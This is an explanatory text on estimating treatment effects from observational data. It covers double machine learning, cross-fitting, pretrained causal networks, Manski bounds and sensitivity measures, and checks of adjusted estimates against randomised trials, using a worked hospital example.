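If a hospital's data has only one yes-or-no confounder, an analyst can estimate m₁, m₀ and e without modelling. With hundreds of covariates, hardly any two patients are alike, so the analyst has to predict these quantities from similar patients. Flexible models can do this, but they usually use regularisation, which pulls their predictions towards an average to avoid fitting noise. Regularisation improves the predictions overall, but it can badly bias an estimate of a treatment effect.

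Suppose an analyst fits one model to the treated patients and another to the untreated, and each model pulls its predictions halfway towards the average death rate in its own group (24.8% or 12.8%).

| | Predicted risk with the drug | Predicted risk without it |
|---|---|---|
| Severe | 27.4% | 26.4% |
| Mild | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Average | 20.9% | 17.9% |

Standardising these predictions makes the drug appear to raise the death rate by 3 points. This is halfway between the correct effect of −6 and the raw difference of +12, because the models understate the effect of severity, which leaves half of the confounding in place.

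Real models can do something similar. Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, simulated patients from the records of 570 people who had undergone a procedure on the bile and pancreatic ducts. The treatment lowered the risk of pancreatitis by 6.2 percentage points. They used TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on millions of simulated tables, to predict outcomes. With 200 patients, standardising the predictions of a single TabPFN model gave an average error of 4.3 points, probably because it gave too little weight to the treatment. Using TabPFN to predict who received the treatment, and then weighting patients based on those predictions, cut the average error to 0.4 points. A plain logistic regression had an average error of 0.5 points under either method.

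Double machine learning reduces this bias by putting flexible models into the doubly robust formula. The error that remains in the death rate under treatment is the average of

(e/ê − 1) × (m₁ − m̂₁),

where the hats mark the estimated versions. Because the two errors multiply, a small error in one model has little effect if the other is nearly right. Statisticians call this orthogonality. In the example, correct propensity scores would remove the bias entirely. If the estimated scores were slightly wrong as well, at 76% and 24% instead of 80% and 20%, the estimated effect would be −3.8 points. That is still too small, but much better than +3. Halving the errors in both models would cut the remaining bias to roughly a quarter.

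This makes slow-learning models usable. If each model's error is about 0.1 with 10,000 patients, the product of the two errors is about 0.01, similar in size to ordinary sampling error.

Another common version works with residuals. The analyst predicts each patient's outcome from the covariates while ignoring treatment, predicts the treatment from the same covariates, and subtracts both predictions from what happened. The estimated effect is

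Σ (treatment residual × outcome residual) / Σ (treatment residual)².

In the hospital, the predicted risks are 32% for severe patients and 5.6% for mild ones. The numerator is −16 for severe patients plus −3.2 for mild ones, and the denominator is 160 for each group, so the result is −19.2/320 = −6 percentage points. This version gives more weight to groups in which close to half the patients were treated. It gives the average effect only if the treatment works equally well for everyone or the weights happen to balance, as they do here because the doctors' treatment rates of 80% and 20% are equally far from 50%.

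### Why the data must be split

Orthogonality does not protect against overfitting. If a model memorises the outcomes of the treated patients, its errors on those patients are zero, so the correction is zero too. The usual solution is cross-fitting. The analyst divides the patients into, say, five parts, trains the models on four of them and predicts for the fifth, then repeats this until every patient has a prediction from models trained without that patient's data.

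Weckstein, Dahabreh and colleagues (2026), in *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?*, simulated datasets with four confounders and a known effect, and checked how often each method's 95% confidence interval contained the true effect with and without cross-fitting. In a simple setting with 1,200 people, the intervals from random forests (averages of many decision trees) contained it 44% of the time without cross-fitting and 84% with it. With 200 people, TabPFN predicted treatment with an AUC of at least 0.95 on people it had already seen and about 0.71 on others, a clear sign of memorisation. Cross-fitting raised the share of TabPFN's intervals that contained the true effect by 27.5 percentage points in the simple setting and 41.5 points in a more complex one.

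Cross-fitting cannot correct a model that has the wrong functional form. In the complex setting, the analyst could see only distorted versions of the confounders. With 1,200 people, ordinary regression was wrong by about 30% of the true effect, and only 5% of its intervals contained the true effect, with or without cross-fitting. The common check of comparing the average recorded covariates of the treated and untreated groups after weighting would not have caught this error. These averages looked well balanced under the regression, although the underlying confounders were not.

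Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, found that badly tuned flexible models could leave as much bias as no adjustment. They recommend averaging over many random splits of the data, because the estimate can change depending on the split.

None of these methods can correct for a confounder that nobody recorded. Suppose that frailty raises the risk of death by 20 points with or without the drug, and that among patients of the same severity, 10% of the treated and 25% of the untreated are frail. If frailty is missing from the data, the drug will look 20 × 0.15 = 3 points better than it is. The estimate would be wrong by 3 points even if the models predicted the recorded data perfectly.

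Adjusting for more confounders can move the estimate further from the truth. *ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) defines the remaining bias as the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people with the same values of the chosen covariates, minus the true average effect among those people. With no covariates, this is 12 − (−6) = 18 points in the example hospital. The paper shows that the biases from two confounders can cancel out, in which case adjusting for only one of them exposes the bias from the other.

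### Designing the comparison first

Some errors come from how an analyst sets up the comparison, and no choice of model will fix them. Suppose 1,000 people leave hospital after a heart attack, and 100 of them die within six months. Half of the 900 survivors then start a drug that does nothing, and 10% of each half die in the next six months. An analyst who counts deaths from the day of discharge finds that 45 of the 450 users died (10%), compared with 145 of the 550 non-users (26%). The drug appears to cut the death rate by more than half because the 100 people who died before they could start it are all counted as non-users.

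Target trial emulation is a way to avoid such mistakes. Before fitting any model, the researcher writes down the trial that would answer the question if it were possible: who could enter, which treatments it would compare, when follow-up would start, and what outcome it would measure. The researcher then looks in the records for the closest match to each item. In this case, follow-up should start at six months, when the survivors either start the drug or do not, and the death rate is then 10% in both groups. If people can start a treatment at many times, the researcher can emulate a series of such trials, as Hernán and colleagues did with the nurses' data.

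Fixing a starting time also makes it easy to exclude mediators by using only variables measured before treatment, as Tjandra and colleagues advise. Among those variables, Young and Dillon favour including any that might be a confounder and using the models to work out the details. But a variable that predicts treatment very well and is linked to the outcome only through treatment, such as a randomly assigned invitation, is best left out. Adjusting for it removes no confounding and makes overlap worse, because some people become almost certain to be treated.

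Where overlap is poor, weights become huge. A treated patient with a propensity score of 1% counts as 100 patients. Trimming means dropping people whose scores are too close to 0 or 1. Young and Dillon did this with observational data on a new Windows feature, which 4.5% of users in the sample had switched on. Using a rule designed to make the estimate as precise as possible, they kept only devices with scores between 2.6% and 97.4%. This removed 32% of the sample, including 8% of the devices with the feature and 33% of those without it.

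The result now applies only to devices whose users had at least a 2.6% chance of switching the feature on, and the feature might work differently on the rest. Young and Dillon trimmed the sample from their randomised experiment in the same way, so that they were comparing results for similar devices.

The change can be large. If the doctors in the example hospital had given the drug to 99% of severe patients, the same rule would drop every severe patient, and the estimated effect would be −2 points, the effect on mild patients, instead of −6. That estimate is correct for mild patients, but a hospital couldn't use it to learn whether severe patients need the drug.

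An analyst who wants only the effect on the treated can safely drop people who would never have been treated, such as well-paid workers in a study of training for the long-term unemployed. But dropping treated people who have no comparable untreated people changes the group that the estimate describes.

### Estimating effects for individuals

An average effect of −6 points doesn't show that the effect is −10 for patients with severe illness and −2 for those with mild illness. Doctors want to know the effect for patients like the one they are treating, and there are several methods for estimating it.

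The simplest adjustment method fits a single outcome model with treatment as one of the inputs, and compares each person's predictions with and without treatment. If the model is heavily regularised, it may make no use of the treatment input, and the estimated effect is then zero for everyone. Fitting separate outcome models for treated and untreated people prevents this, but works poorly when one group is much smaller than the other.

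Suppose half of the people in a population are young, and a drug lowers everyone's risk by 2 points. Without the drug, the risk is 10% for young people and 30% for old people. A model trained on 10,000 untreated people learns this difference. A second model, trained on 100 treated people, has too little data to learn it and predicts 18% for everyone. Subtracting the first model's predictions from the second's suggests that the drug raises the risk for the young by 8 points and lowers it for the old by 12. The average effect of −2 points is correct, but the drug actually has the same effect on both groups.

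A causal forest is designed to find differences in the effect directly. It builds many decision trees, each of which divides people into groups whose estimated effects differ as much as possible. It then compares treated and untreated people within each group and averages the results over the trees. Typically, one part of the data determines the groups and another supplies the estimates, so that a chance difference that shaped the groups does not also distort the estimates. But every group needs both treated and untreated people. A widely used version of the job-training data has 185 participants and about 16,000 non-participants, so a group of 100 men would contain about one participant on average. Larger groups would contain more participants but hide real differences between the men.

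A doubly robust learner uses the doubly robust formula to compute a stand-in for each person's unknown treatment effect, then trains a model to predict these values from the covariates. The values are right on average but extremely noisy. In the example hospital, a mild patient who took the drug gets a value of +478 points if they died and −22 points if they survived. Since 4% died and 96% survived, these values average −2 points. But in a subgroup of only 20 mild patients, one more death among the treated would shift the estimate by 25 points.

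Stith and colleagues found that modeling the effect directly can give larger errors than subtracting one prediction from another, although Tjandra and colleagues regard direct methods as often more robust. Stith and colleagues used simulated versions of the job-training data, with realistic covariates and patterns of participation but simulated earnings, so they knew the true effect for each man. Subtracting the predictions of separate outcome models gave typical errors of about $9,000 with the larger comparison group and $13,700 with the smaller one. A doubly robust learner, which modeled the effect directly with a causal forest as its last step, did worst, with errors of about $13,500 and $24,100, most likely because so few men took part, which makes some of the weights enormous. Even the smallest errors are large compared with the roughly $1,500 that the 185 real participants earned on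 average in 1975, so none of these estimates would be a good basis for deciding which man to train.

### Models pretrained on simulated causal problems

Since 2025, researchers have tried to replace much of this work with a single pretrained network. To train one, a developer generates a random causal system and simulates a table of observational records from it. The developer then forces the treatment on or off in the same system to find the true effect. The network learns to predict that effect from the observational table alone. After training on many such problems, it can estimate the effect in a new dataset without further training.

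Robertson, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *Do-PFN* that their network made accurate estimates on simulated problems without being told which variables cause which. *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) introduced CausalFM, a family of models for different situations, such as when an instrument is available. CausalPFN was trained only on simulations in which unconfoundedness and overlap hold.

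The simulations used to train such a network determine what it can estimate. Given data from the hospital that did not record severity, a network trained only on unconfounded problems will report the 12-point gap in death rates as the drug's effect, with high confidence if there are enough patients. A network also trained on problems with hidden confounding should report a wide range of possible effects. Stith and colleagues cite a proof that CausalPFN's estimates converge on the truth as data accumulate only if the effect is identifiable across its training problems.

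Stith and colleagues also compared these networks with carefully tuned conventional methods on the simulated job-training data. The errors below are for the average effect and are given as a percentage of its true size.

| Method | Error with the larger comparison group | Error with the smaller comparison group | Typical running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 17% | 24% | 18 seconds |
| Do-PFN | 88% | 89% | 2 minutes |
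| CausalFM | 94% | 95% | 31 seconds |
| Separate outcome models | 28% | 4% | 30 minutes |
| Double machine learning | 34% | 29% | 30 minutes |
| Propensity weighting | 15% | 8% | Not given |

CausalPFN was competitive with the tuned methods and about 100 times faster. It also matched the separate outcome models on individual effects, with typical errors of about $9,000 and $14,000. Do-PFN and CausalFM found only a small part of the effect. The simulation guaranteed unconfoundedness, which suits CausalPFN's training particularly well.

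Its measure of uncertainty is less reliable. In the pancreatitis simulation with 200 patients, Mourao and colleagues found that CausalPFN's 95% intervals contained the true effect only 76% of the time. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (Melnychuk, Balazadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies one possible cause: the simulated problems can build into a network an assumption of little confounding, even from recorded covariates, and this assumption may persist however much data the network receives. They add the correction term from the doubly robust formula to the network's output, which produced well-calibrated uncertainty in their experiments without retraining the whole network.

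*Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026) proposes training the network on each simulated person's outcomes with and without treatment together. Chance factors that affect both outcomes then cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, so the network can learn the treatment's effect from fewer people.

An alternative is to use a pretrained network only for prediction and keep the conventional formulas for the causal step. Weckstein and colleagues tested this approach with TabPFN. In their complex setting with 5,000 people, TabPFN combined with a doubly robust estimator was wrong by less than 2% of the true effect, compared with 8–10% for three combinations of conventional models and nearly 30% for ordinary regression. In each of 35 further settings based on real data about mothers and children, TabPFN with cross-fitting had the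 lowest typical error.

Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects*, also found this division of labour competitive. They simulated each dataset once and varied which extra variables they gave the methods: the confounder itself, rough substitutes for it, an instrument, or a mediator that carried the whole effect. No pretrained causal network was best in every case, and TabPFN with the right formula for each case beat several of them. Jung and colleagues could choose the right formula because they had built the datasets and knew each variable's role. Someone working with hospital records has to work out those roles from knowledge of how the doctors made their decisions.

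## The case for reporting a range instead of a single estimate

People who know a hospital well can disagree about whether its records cover everything that influenced the doctors' decisions. An adjusted estimate is a single number regardless, and its confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for uncertainty about the assumptions.

The economist Charles Manski has argued since 1990 that researchers should report every effect compatible with the data and their stated assumptions. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) treats each patient's outcome under the treatment they did not receive as missing data. Researchers can use assumptions to make up for the missing outcomes, but stronger assumptions make the conclusion less credible, which he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility". Researchers who disagree about strong assumptions may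 still agree on weak ones, and therefore on the range of effects that the weak ones imply.

Manski thinks researchers prefer single numbers because other scientists and the public reward definite answers. Reporting a range is now common in econometrics, but Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, calls it "essentially non-existent" in medical journals.

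### What the records show without assumptions

For a yes-or-no outcome such as death, the range takes only a few lines to derive. If everyone gets the drug,

death rate = share treated × death rate of the treated + share untreated × death rate the untreated would have had with the drug.

The records supply everything except the last quantity, which must lie between 0% and 100%. Return to the example hospital and suppose that nobody recorded severity. Half of the patients got the drug and 24.8% of them died, so the death rate with everyone on the drug lies between 0.5 × 24.8% = 12.4% and 12.4% + 50% = 62.4%. The untreated died at a rate of 12.8%, so by the same argument the death rate with nobody on the drug lies between 6.4% and 56.4%. The average treatment effect is therefore between

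12.4 − 56.4 = −44 points and 62.4 − 6.4 = +56 points.

These limits on the treatment effect, known as Manski's bounds, are always 100 percentage points apart for a yes-or-no outcome, because the two unknown rates widen the range by the share of patients untreated and the share treated, which add up to 100%. Without any records, the effect could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the records halve the range. A larger sample would locate the two ends more precisely but not bring them closer together. The range also always includes zero, as *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (2022) points out, since every patient might have had the same outcome with or without treatment.

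Recording severity does not narrow this range by itself. The bounds are −64 to +36 for severe patients and −24 to +76 for mild ones, which average to the same −44 to +56. Severity helps only if the analyst also assumes something about how doctors chose among equally ill patients.

### Narrowing the range with assumptions

If we assume that the drug never causes a death, the effect cannot be above zero, and the range shrinks to −44 to 0. This monotonicity assumption is strong because it rules out harm in advance. An analyst who instead assumed that the drug never prevents a death would get a range of 0 to +56, which excludes the true effect of −6. The records are compatible with both assumptions.

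Another monotonicity assumption, which the teaching notes *Manski Bounds* call monotone treatment selection, concerns how doctors choose whom to treat. It assumes that the treated patients would have died at least as often as the untreated if both groups had received the same care. The untreated would then have had a death rate of at most 24.8% with the drug, and the treated at least 12.8% without it. The range becomes −44 to +12 percentage points, so the raw difference of +12 is now the worst case instead of the estimate. This assumption is easier to defend, since doctors can say whether they gave the drug to sicker patients.

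| Assumption | Effect on deaths, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −44 to +56 |
| Treated patients were at least as likely to die, given the same care | −44 to +12 |
| The drug never causes a death | −44 to 0 |
| The drug never causes a death, and at most half of the treated would have died without it | −19 to 0 |
| Treated and untreated patients had the same prospects | +12 |

The bottom row is the most precise and the only one that excludes the true value. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends this kind of reporting, which shows how much each added assumption narrows the range.

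Comparing groups of patients can narrow the range further. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for the chance of survival under some treatment. If the three groups of patients have the same prospects, the true figure must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 50% and 60%. The 40–70% range doesn't affect this result, even though it is the narrowest.

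### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

Sensitivity analysis tests how much hidden confounding an adjusted estimate could withstand. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a version that is a compromise between trusting the comparison and assuming nothing. Suppose that, given the same care, the treated patients would have died at k times the rate of the untreated. Then the untreated would have had a death rate of 24.8%/k with the drug, and the treated 12.8% × k without it. The estimated effect is +12 percentage points if k is 1, zero if k is 1.94, and −9 if k is 3. An analyst who believes k is between 1 and 3 can report a range of −9 to +12 points. The true ratio is about 2.6 without the drug and 2.7 with it.

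**The E-value** describes the confounder itself. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived the inequality behind it. Let a be how many times as common the confounder is among the treated as among the untreated, and b how many times it multiplies the risk of death. In the most damaging case, all of the treated have it and a fraction 1/a of the untreated do. If the drug does nothing, the treated die at b times the baseline rate and the untreated at 1 + (b − 1)/a times. Dividing one by the other gives the largest risk ratio that such a confounder can produce:

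a × b / (a + b − 1).

The E-value is the value of a and b, when they are equal, at which this matches the observed risk ratio RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

In the hospital, the risk ratio is 24.8/12.8 = 1.94 and the E-value is about 3.3. A confounder with both ratios at 3.3 could account for the whole association. If one ratio is smaller, the other must be larger, and neither can be below 1.94.

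Severity easily passes this threshold. It is 4 times as common among the treated (80% against 20%), and it multiplies the risk of death by 6.7 without the drug and 7.5 with it. Ding and VanderWeele use the larger figure, so the formula gives 4 × 7.5/10.5 = 2.86. Dividing the observed ratio of 1.94 by 2.86 gives 0.68, so confounding this strong could produce the observed ratio even if the drug cut deaths by up to 32%. The drug actually cuts deaths by 26%, from 23% to 17%.

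The method grew out of the dispute over smoking. In 1957, the statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both smoking and lung cancer. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports a risk ratio of 10.7 in US data from 1958, which gives an E-value of 20.9. For the gene to explain this ratio, smokers would have to carry it at least 10.7 times as often as non-smokers, which is hard to believe. Much weaker confounding could explain a weak association. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of only 1.43 for a risk ratio of 1.1.

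**Rosenbaum's bounds** apply to matched pairs, in which one of two people with the same recorded covariates got the treatment. If no unrecorded factor influenced who got the treatment, each person was equally likely to be the treated one. Rosenbaum lets their odds of treatment differ by a factor of up to Γ (gamma), so the chance that either person was the treated one lies between 1/(1 + Γ) and Γ/(1 + Γ). The analyst then finds the largest p-value that any chances in this range could produce.

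Suppose exactly one patient died in each of 100 pairs, and the untreated patient died in 65 of them. The probability that a useless drug would produce a result at least this favourable is about 0.002 if Γ is 1, but could be as high as 0.02 if Γ is 1.2 and 0.18 if Γ is 1.5. In a matched version of the job-training data, *A First Course in Causal Inference* found that the result stopped being significant at a Γ of about 1.23, so a small hidden difference between the men would be enough to undermine it. In the example hospital, leaving out severity corresponds to a Γ of 16, because the odds of treatment are 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones.

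The omitted-variable approach starts from an identity for linear regression. The bias from leaving out a variable equals its effect on the outcome multiplied by the difference in the variable's average between treated and untreated people. In the hospital example, a regression that includes severity estimates its effect at 30 points, and the share of severe patients differs by 0.6 between the two groups. The bias is therefore 30 × 0.6 = 18 points, which is the gap between −6 and +12.

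Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett rewrote this identity in terms of the share of variation that a confounder explains. A confounder that explained about 14% of the variation in treatment, and 14% of the variation in deaths that treatment leaves unexplained, would reduce the +12 to zero. Severity explains 36% of the first and about 10% of the second, which is more than enough to do that. Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues extended the approach to flexible models, so an analyst can use it alongside double machine learning.

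A simpler measure is the G-value, which *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding in Medical Product Development and Evaluation* (2023) defines as the distance from zero effect to the nearer end of the confidence interval. In the hospital it is 8.6 points. The G-value shows how large the bias would have to be for the interval to reach zero, but not what kind of confounder could cause that bias.

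### Objections to ranges and sensitivity tests

Many researchers find Manski's bounds too wide to use. In 1954, William Cochran and two other statisticians proposed a similar worst-case analysis for surveys with missing answers, but Cochran later found the resulting errors too large to be useful. Earnings have no natural upper limit, so without further assumptions the range for a training programme's effect can be infinite. The ends of the range can also be absurd. The drug could add 56 points to the death rate only if all 1,000 patients who did not get it would have died if they had taken it, and all 1,000 who did get it would have survived without it.

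Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data establish on their own. If nobody believes the extremes, the researcher can state an assumption that rules them out and report the narrower range. This is a good reply to anyone who would report a point estimate without stating the assumption behind it. But it also implies that the no-assumption range is only a starting point, and that the useful work is in defending assumptions that narrow it.

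Bounds can also leave out evidence that is in the data. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) notes that two datasets can give the same bounds on the average effect even though only one contains clear evidence of a benefit for the people whose treatment the instrument changed. Manski regards the effect on that group as the wrong target for policy, and accuses researchers of choosing it because they can estimate it. Reporting both the bounds and the effect on that group, as *Instrumental Variables* suggests, keeps the information from each.

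A different weakness of sensitivity analysis is that nobody knows how strong the hidden confounder is. Critics of the E-value point out that it is only the risk ratio on another scale. It also depends on which covariates the study has already adjusted for, so an E-value of 3 may be more reassuring in one study than in another. The usual solution is to benchmark against recorded covariates. The analyst pretends that one is missing, measures how strongly it is linked to treatment and outcome, and asks whether a hidden confounder could plausibly be stronger. *A First Course in Causal Inference* reports no known formal justification for this.

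Comparing an E-value with the recorded confounders can mislead, as the example hospital shows. Suppose its records contained sex and diabetes, each with a risk ratio of about 1.5, but not severity. An E-value of 3.3 would then look very safe, and the analyst would conclude that the drug kills people. Hidden confounders need not resemble recorded ones, particularly if doctors rely on things they see at the bedside but never write down. In Young and Dillon's software study, the estimate passed a benchmark against the strongest recorded confounder and was still wrong. They recommend also testing whether confounding could push the effect past other values that matter, such as the cost of the treatment.

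A single figure for the whole population can also hide which patients the bias affects most. *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (Demirel, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lump in the thyroid. A family history of cancer may decide whether a young man gets a biopsy, but matter much less for an older woman who had radiation exposure, since she would get one anyway. If nobody records family history, the bias could be large for patients like him and small for patients like her.

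Finally, these methods address only confounding. The nurses' relative risk of 0.64 for combined hormones has an E-value of 2.5, but the E-value does not account for the error caused by when follow-up began.

### Acting on a range

A doctor often needs to know only which option is better, not the exact size of the effect. If the drug never causes a death and has no other drawbacks, the range of −44 to 0 is enough to justify giving it to everyone. If its side effects are as bad as 2 deaths per 100 patients, the same range is not enough to decide, because the benefit could be larger or smaller than that harm.

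When the range doesn't show which option is better, Manski recommends an explicit decision rule. The maximin rule is to choose the option with the best worst case. With Manski's bounds for the hospital, up to 62.4% of patients could die if everyone gets the drug and up to 56.4% if nobody does, so under this rule the hospital would withhold the drug.

The minimax-regret rule looks at how much worse each option could be than the best one available. Giving everyone the drug could cost 56 extra deaths per 100 patients, and withholding it could cost 44, so this rule also withholds it if everyone must get the same treatment. But if the hospital can divide its patients, the rule gives the drug to 44% of them:

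- If the drug prevents 44 deaths per 100, the 56% who go without it lose 0.56 × 44 = 24.6.
- If the drug causes 56 deaths per 100, the 44% who get it lose 0.44 × 56 = 24.6.

Splitting the patients cuts the worst possible regret from 44 to about 25. Some people will object to treating similar patients differently. But if the hospital chooses the 44% by lottery, it has started a randomised trial, which can give it much better evidence for its next decision.

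These calculations ignore sampling error, which is reasonable for large databases. *Local Asymptotics for Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (2026) recommends putting the estimated bounds directly into the rule when there is enough data. With smaller samples, regret is the probability of choosing the wrong treatment multiplied by the harm of doing so. Manski prefers this measure to conventional significance tests, which typically allow a 5% chance of adopting a treatment that is no better and a 10–20% chance of missing one that is better, however much harm either mistake would do.

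The rules still depend on the ends of the range, however implausible those are. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, describes this as a common criticism of minimax reasoning and suggests updating the worst case once the data have ruled out some possibilities. If all the patients in the hospital had to be treated alike, both rules would withhold a drug that prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients, because in one scenario giving it to those who have not yet taken it would kill them all.

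The alternative is to assign probabilities to the values in the range and choose the option with the best expected result. Someone with no evidence who treated every effect from −44 to +56 as equally likely would expect +6 and also withhold the drug, so the probabilities need to be based on evidence. One possible source is the size of the errors in earlier observational studies that researchers could compare with trials.

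## Do adjusted estimates match randomised results?

Researchers can measure the error of an adjusted estimate when a randomised trial has already estimated the same effect. They keep the trial's treated group but replace its control group with untreated people from other records. They then adjust for the recorded differences between the two groups and compare the resulting estimate with the trial's.

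Both estimates use the same treated people, so any gap between the estimates comes from the comparison groups. Suppose the graduates of a course earn $20,000 a year on average, the trial's control group earns $17,000, and the estimate from the adjusted records is that the graduates would have earned $16,000 without the course. The estimated effect is then $3,000 from the trial and $4,000 from the records. Part of the $1,000 gap may be chance, since both comparison groups are samples. The rest is bias, the part of the selection term that adjustment did not remove.

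### The job-training data

The economist Robert LaLonde made this test famous in 1986, using the job-training programme of the 1970s. Imbens and Xu recount his study. In the trial, the programme raised yearly earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. For the men, LaLonde kept the 297 participants and replaced the 425 controls with the two large groups of ordinary men from national surveys, or with smaller subsets he chose to resemble the participants more closely. He then estimated the programme's effect using seven kinds of regression.

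With the trial's own controls, all seven gave similar answers. With the survey groups, the answers varied widely and were often large and negative, as if the training had cut the men's earnings. Testing how well each regression fitted the data did little to show which to use. LaLonde also tried models that included the decision to enrol. Their estimates were somewhat closer to the trial's result, but there was still a "considerable range of imprecise estimates".

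Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba replied in 1999 with a reanalysis of LaLonde's data. They kept only the men whose 1974 earnings were on record, which left 185 participants and 260 controls. In this subset, the trial's estimate was $1,794. They used propensity scores to discard survey men who resembled no participant, then compared the rest with the participants. Their estimates came close to the trial's, and they concluded that the method worked because it excluded men who weren't comparable.

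Imbens and Xu repeated the exercise with nine adjustment methods, including double machine learning. They ran each method on all the men, and again after trimming the data to participants and survey men with similar propensity scores.

| Comparison group | Trial's estimate | Raw difference | Adjusted estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger survey, all men | $1,794 | −$8,497 | All positive, several near $1,794 |
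| Larger survey, trimmed | $1,911 | $1,483 | Clustered around $1,911 |
| Smaller survey, all men | $1,794 | −$15,204 | $4 to $2,420 |
| Smaller survey, trimmed | $306 | −$1,505 | All negative |

Trimming made the estimates from different methods similar within each survey. With the larger survey, they were close to the trial's result, but with the smaller one they were negative, whereas the trial found a small positive effect. The trimmed samples were small enough that chance could explain this difference.

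Trimming also changed the effect being estimated, because it removed some of the participants. That is why the trial's own estimate fell from $1,794 to $306 in the bottom row. Young and Dillon trimmed the same data by a somewhat looser rule, and with the smaller survey the trial's estimate was still $1,775. Three of their four methods then gave about $1,000, with wide margins of error, and the other gave about −$1,300. So whether adjusted estimates from the smaller survey match the trial's depends a good deal on which men are kept.

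### Placebo tests on earlier earnings

Most researchers who adjust for confounders have no trial to check their estimates against. They can still look for confounding with a placebo test, which estimates the "effect" of a treatment on something that happened before it. Here the obvious choice is earnings in 1975, before the training began. The analyst adjusts for 1974 earnings and the men's background, but not for 1975 earnings or employment. If this adjustment removes the confounding, the estimate should be zero.

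Imbens and Xu got an estimate close to zero when they used the trial's controls. When they used controls from either survey, every method gave a large negative estimate, even after trimming. The participants were already earning much less in 1975 than survey men with similar recorded characteristics.

This is strong evidence that the groups differed, but it doesn't prove that the main estimates are wrong, because the main analysis adjusts for 1975 earnings. The analysis could still be sound if those earnings capture whatever set the participants apart, but not if the participants differed in something like perseverance, which would still affect their 1978 earnings. The placebo test can't show which is true.

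Other results from Imbens and Xu make the good match with the larger survey look like luck. In LaLonde's original sample of men, which has no 1974 earnings, modern methods gave mostly negative estimates. Even in the subset where the average estimate matched the trial's, the estimated effects for individual participants ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 before trimming, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the trial's data. This suggests errors in opposite directions partly cancelled in the average. For the women, many methods came close to the trial's result with one of the surveys, though with wide margins of error. A placebo test on the number of children they had in 1975 failed there too.

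*A joint test of unconfoundedness and common trends* (Huber and Oeß, 2024) compares two ways of using earlier earnings. An analyst can adjust for them, or subtract them and compare how much each group's earnings changed. Comparing changes is valid if, without the training, similar men in both groups would have had the same average change. If the assumptions behind both approaches hold, the two estimates should agree, so a clear disagreement means that at least one assumption is false. Huber and Oeß found no clear disagreement when they compared LaLonde's participants with the smaller survey. This is only weak evidence that the assumptions hold, because the two estimates can share a bias and a small sample can hide a real disagreement.

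Placebo tests are more useful when the data include a longer history. Imbens and Xu also reanalysed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players from the 1980s, used to study how the size of a prize affected later earnings. The survey recorded six years of earnings before the win, and the placebo tests showed no sign of confounding, as one would hope when luck largely determined who won how much.

### Advertising on Facebook

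The job-training data contain a few hundred trainees and about ten background facts on each. Facebook has data on far more people, and far more facts about each. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, analysed 663 randomised comparisons from 563 advertising experiments in the United States, with about 7.9 billion user records in total. Each experiment randomly assigned users to a test group, which could see the advertisement, or a control group, which could not. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the advertisement.

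Gordon and colleagues set the control group aside to imitate an advertiser who had not run an experiment. They compared test-group users who saw the advertisement with those who did not, adjusting for more than 5,000 features. These included age, interests, past purchases from the advertiser, and Facebook's forecast of how likely the user was to respond. They used deep neural networks in both double machine learning and an older method that compares users with similar propensity scores.

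They report each result as a lift, the percentage by which seeing the advertisement raised the share of users who took some action.

| Type of action | Median lift, randomised | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, propensity-score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

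An advertiser using the better of the two methods would overestimate the effect of a typical campaign by a factor of three to five. A small absolute error in the estimate of how many users would have bought the product anyway can produce an overestimate this large. Suppose 1.05% of the users who saw an advertisement bought the product, and 1% would have bought it without the advertisement, a lift of 5%. If the adjusted comparison estimates that 0.85% would have bought it anyway, the lift appears to be 24%.

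The bias comes from how Facebook chooses which advertisements to show. It holds an auction for each advertising slot, and the winner depends on the bids, who else is bidding at that moment, and forecasts that Facebook keeps updating. People who spend more time online take part in more auctions, and they also buy more online whether or not they see a given advertisement. Facebook does not normally keep the details of each auction, so the analysts could not adjust for them. Gordon and colleagues think this is more a "data problem" than a "model problem".

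Both methods did better for campaigns aimed at new customers than for those aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser. They also did better when fewer of the test group saw the advertisement, which left more people to compare with.

### When the trial and the records ask different questions

An adjusted estimate can differ from a trial's result even without confounding, because the two studies may have measured different things. The US project RCT-DUPLICATE used insurance claims to imitate 32 drug trials, and Wang, Schneeweiss and colleagues reported the results in *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses* (2023). The correlation between the claims-based estimates and the trials' estimates was 0.82 across all 32 trials, 0.93 for the 16 that the team could copy closely, and 0.53 for the other 16.

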